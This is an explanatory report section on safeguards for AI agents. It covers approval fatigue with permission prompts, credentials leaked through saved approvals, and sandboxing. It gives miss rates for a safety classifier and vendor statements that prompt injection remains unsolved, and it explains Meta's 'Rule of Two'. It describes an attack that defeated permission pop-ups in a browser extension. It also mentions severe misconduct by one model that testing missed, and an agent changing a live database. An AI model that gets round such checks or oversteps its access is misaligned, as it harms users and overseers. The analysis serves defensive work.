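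### Approval prompts in practice

Many suppliers rely on a person to catch whatever their other safeguards miss. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's users approve 93% of its permission prompts. A careful user would do the same if 93% of the requests were harmless, so the approval rate alone does not establish fatigue, though it is often taken as evidence of it. Judging this safeguard requires knowing what share of harmful requests users approve, which cannot be calculated from the overall approval rate.

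There are other signs that attention declines. ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks* cites a warning from Zenity researchers that people who grant permissions repeatedly may stop reading the details. Anthropic found in February 2026 that new users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. However, experienced users interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved from approving each step to supervising the whole task, which works for mistakes they can still reverse, but not for irreversible ones such as leaking an email.

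A permission prompt also protects the user only if the system then takes the action the user approved. Notebookcheck reports that Zenity advised against relying on permission pop-ups, because its attack had defeated them in Claude's browser extension. Saved approvals can expose credentials. Claude Code records approved commands in a local file, and these commands sometimes include passwords or access keys. Check Point's researchers found that developers had accidentally published this file in 428 of about 46,500 software packages, and about one in 13 of those files contained working credentials.

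Developers have responded by asking users for approval less often. Anthropic reported that its sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use, because commands that cannot leave the sandbox need no approval. Auto mode replaces many of the remaining prompts with a classifier, and the software asks the user if the classifier denies three actions in a row. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

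A classifier does not get tired, and people may read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them. But no published study compares the classifier with real users on the same harmful actions, so it is unclear which misses more. The sandbox is the better replacement where it fits the task, because it removes the need for a judgement.

### What developers and agencies are willing to promise

None of the major developers promises that its agents will resist every prompt injection. When OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an unsolved problem. That December the company wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. OpenAI offered faster repairs, using an automated attacker to find new injections and then training the model to resist them. It also advised people to use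 the agent without logging in to their accounts where possible.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded about 1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser. It said this was still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune. Anthropic also reports known faults in its system cards, which describe the tests it runs on models before release. According to the September assessment, the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that recent models still sometimes show biased reasoning, though less than older ones. These disclosures are useful, but they cover only what the developer thought to test. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release testing gave no warning of misconduct as severe as that of Mythos 5.

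Public advice is similarly cautious. In an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He recommends limiting what a system can do, and advises designers to consider not using a language model if they cannot accept the remaining risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes security in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) as a responsibility that developers share with the companies that deploy agents and with their users. This is reasonable, since the deploying company controls the permissions, but it also means that no single party vouches for the combined system.

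Meta proposed the most concrete rule, the "Rule of Two", in October 2025. It allows an agent that works without supervision to have at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate outside. If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions or another reliable check must validate them. The email assistant has all three, because it reads both strangers' messages and confidential ones and sends email. It would need a person's approval or a check such as the one on the recipient's address.

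Software can enforce the rule without judging any text if someone has classified the agent's tools and data correctly. But the rule addresses attacks through untrusted input, and Meta warns that following it does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. The Replit agent could access and change a live database but had apparently read nothing untrusted, so it had only two of the three properties. The rule would have allowed it to work unsupervised.
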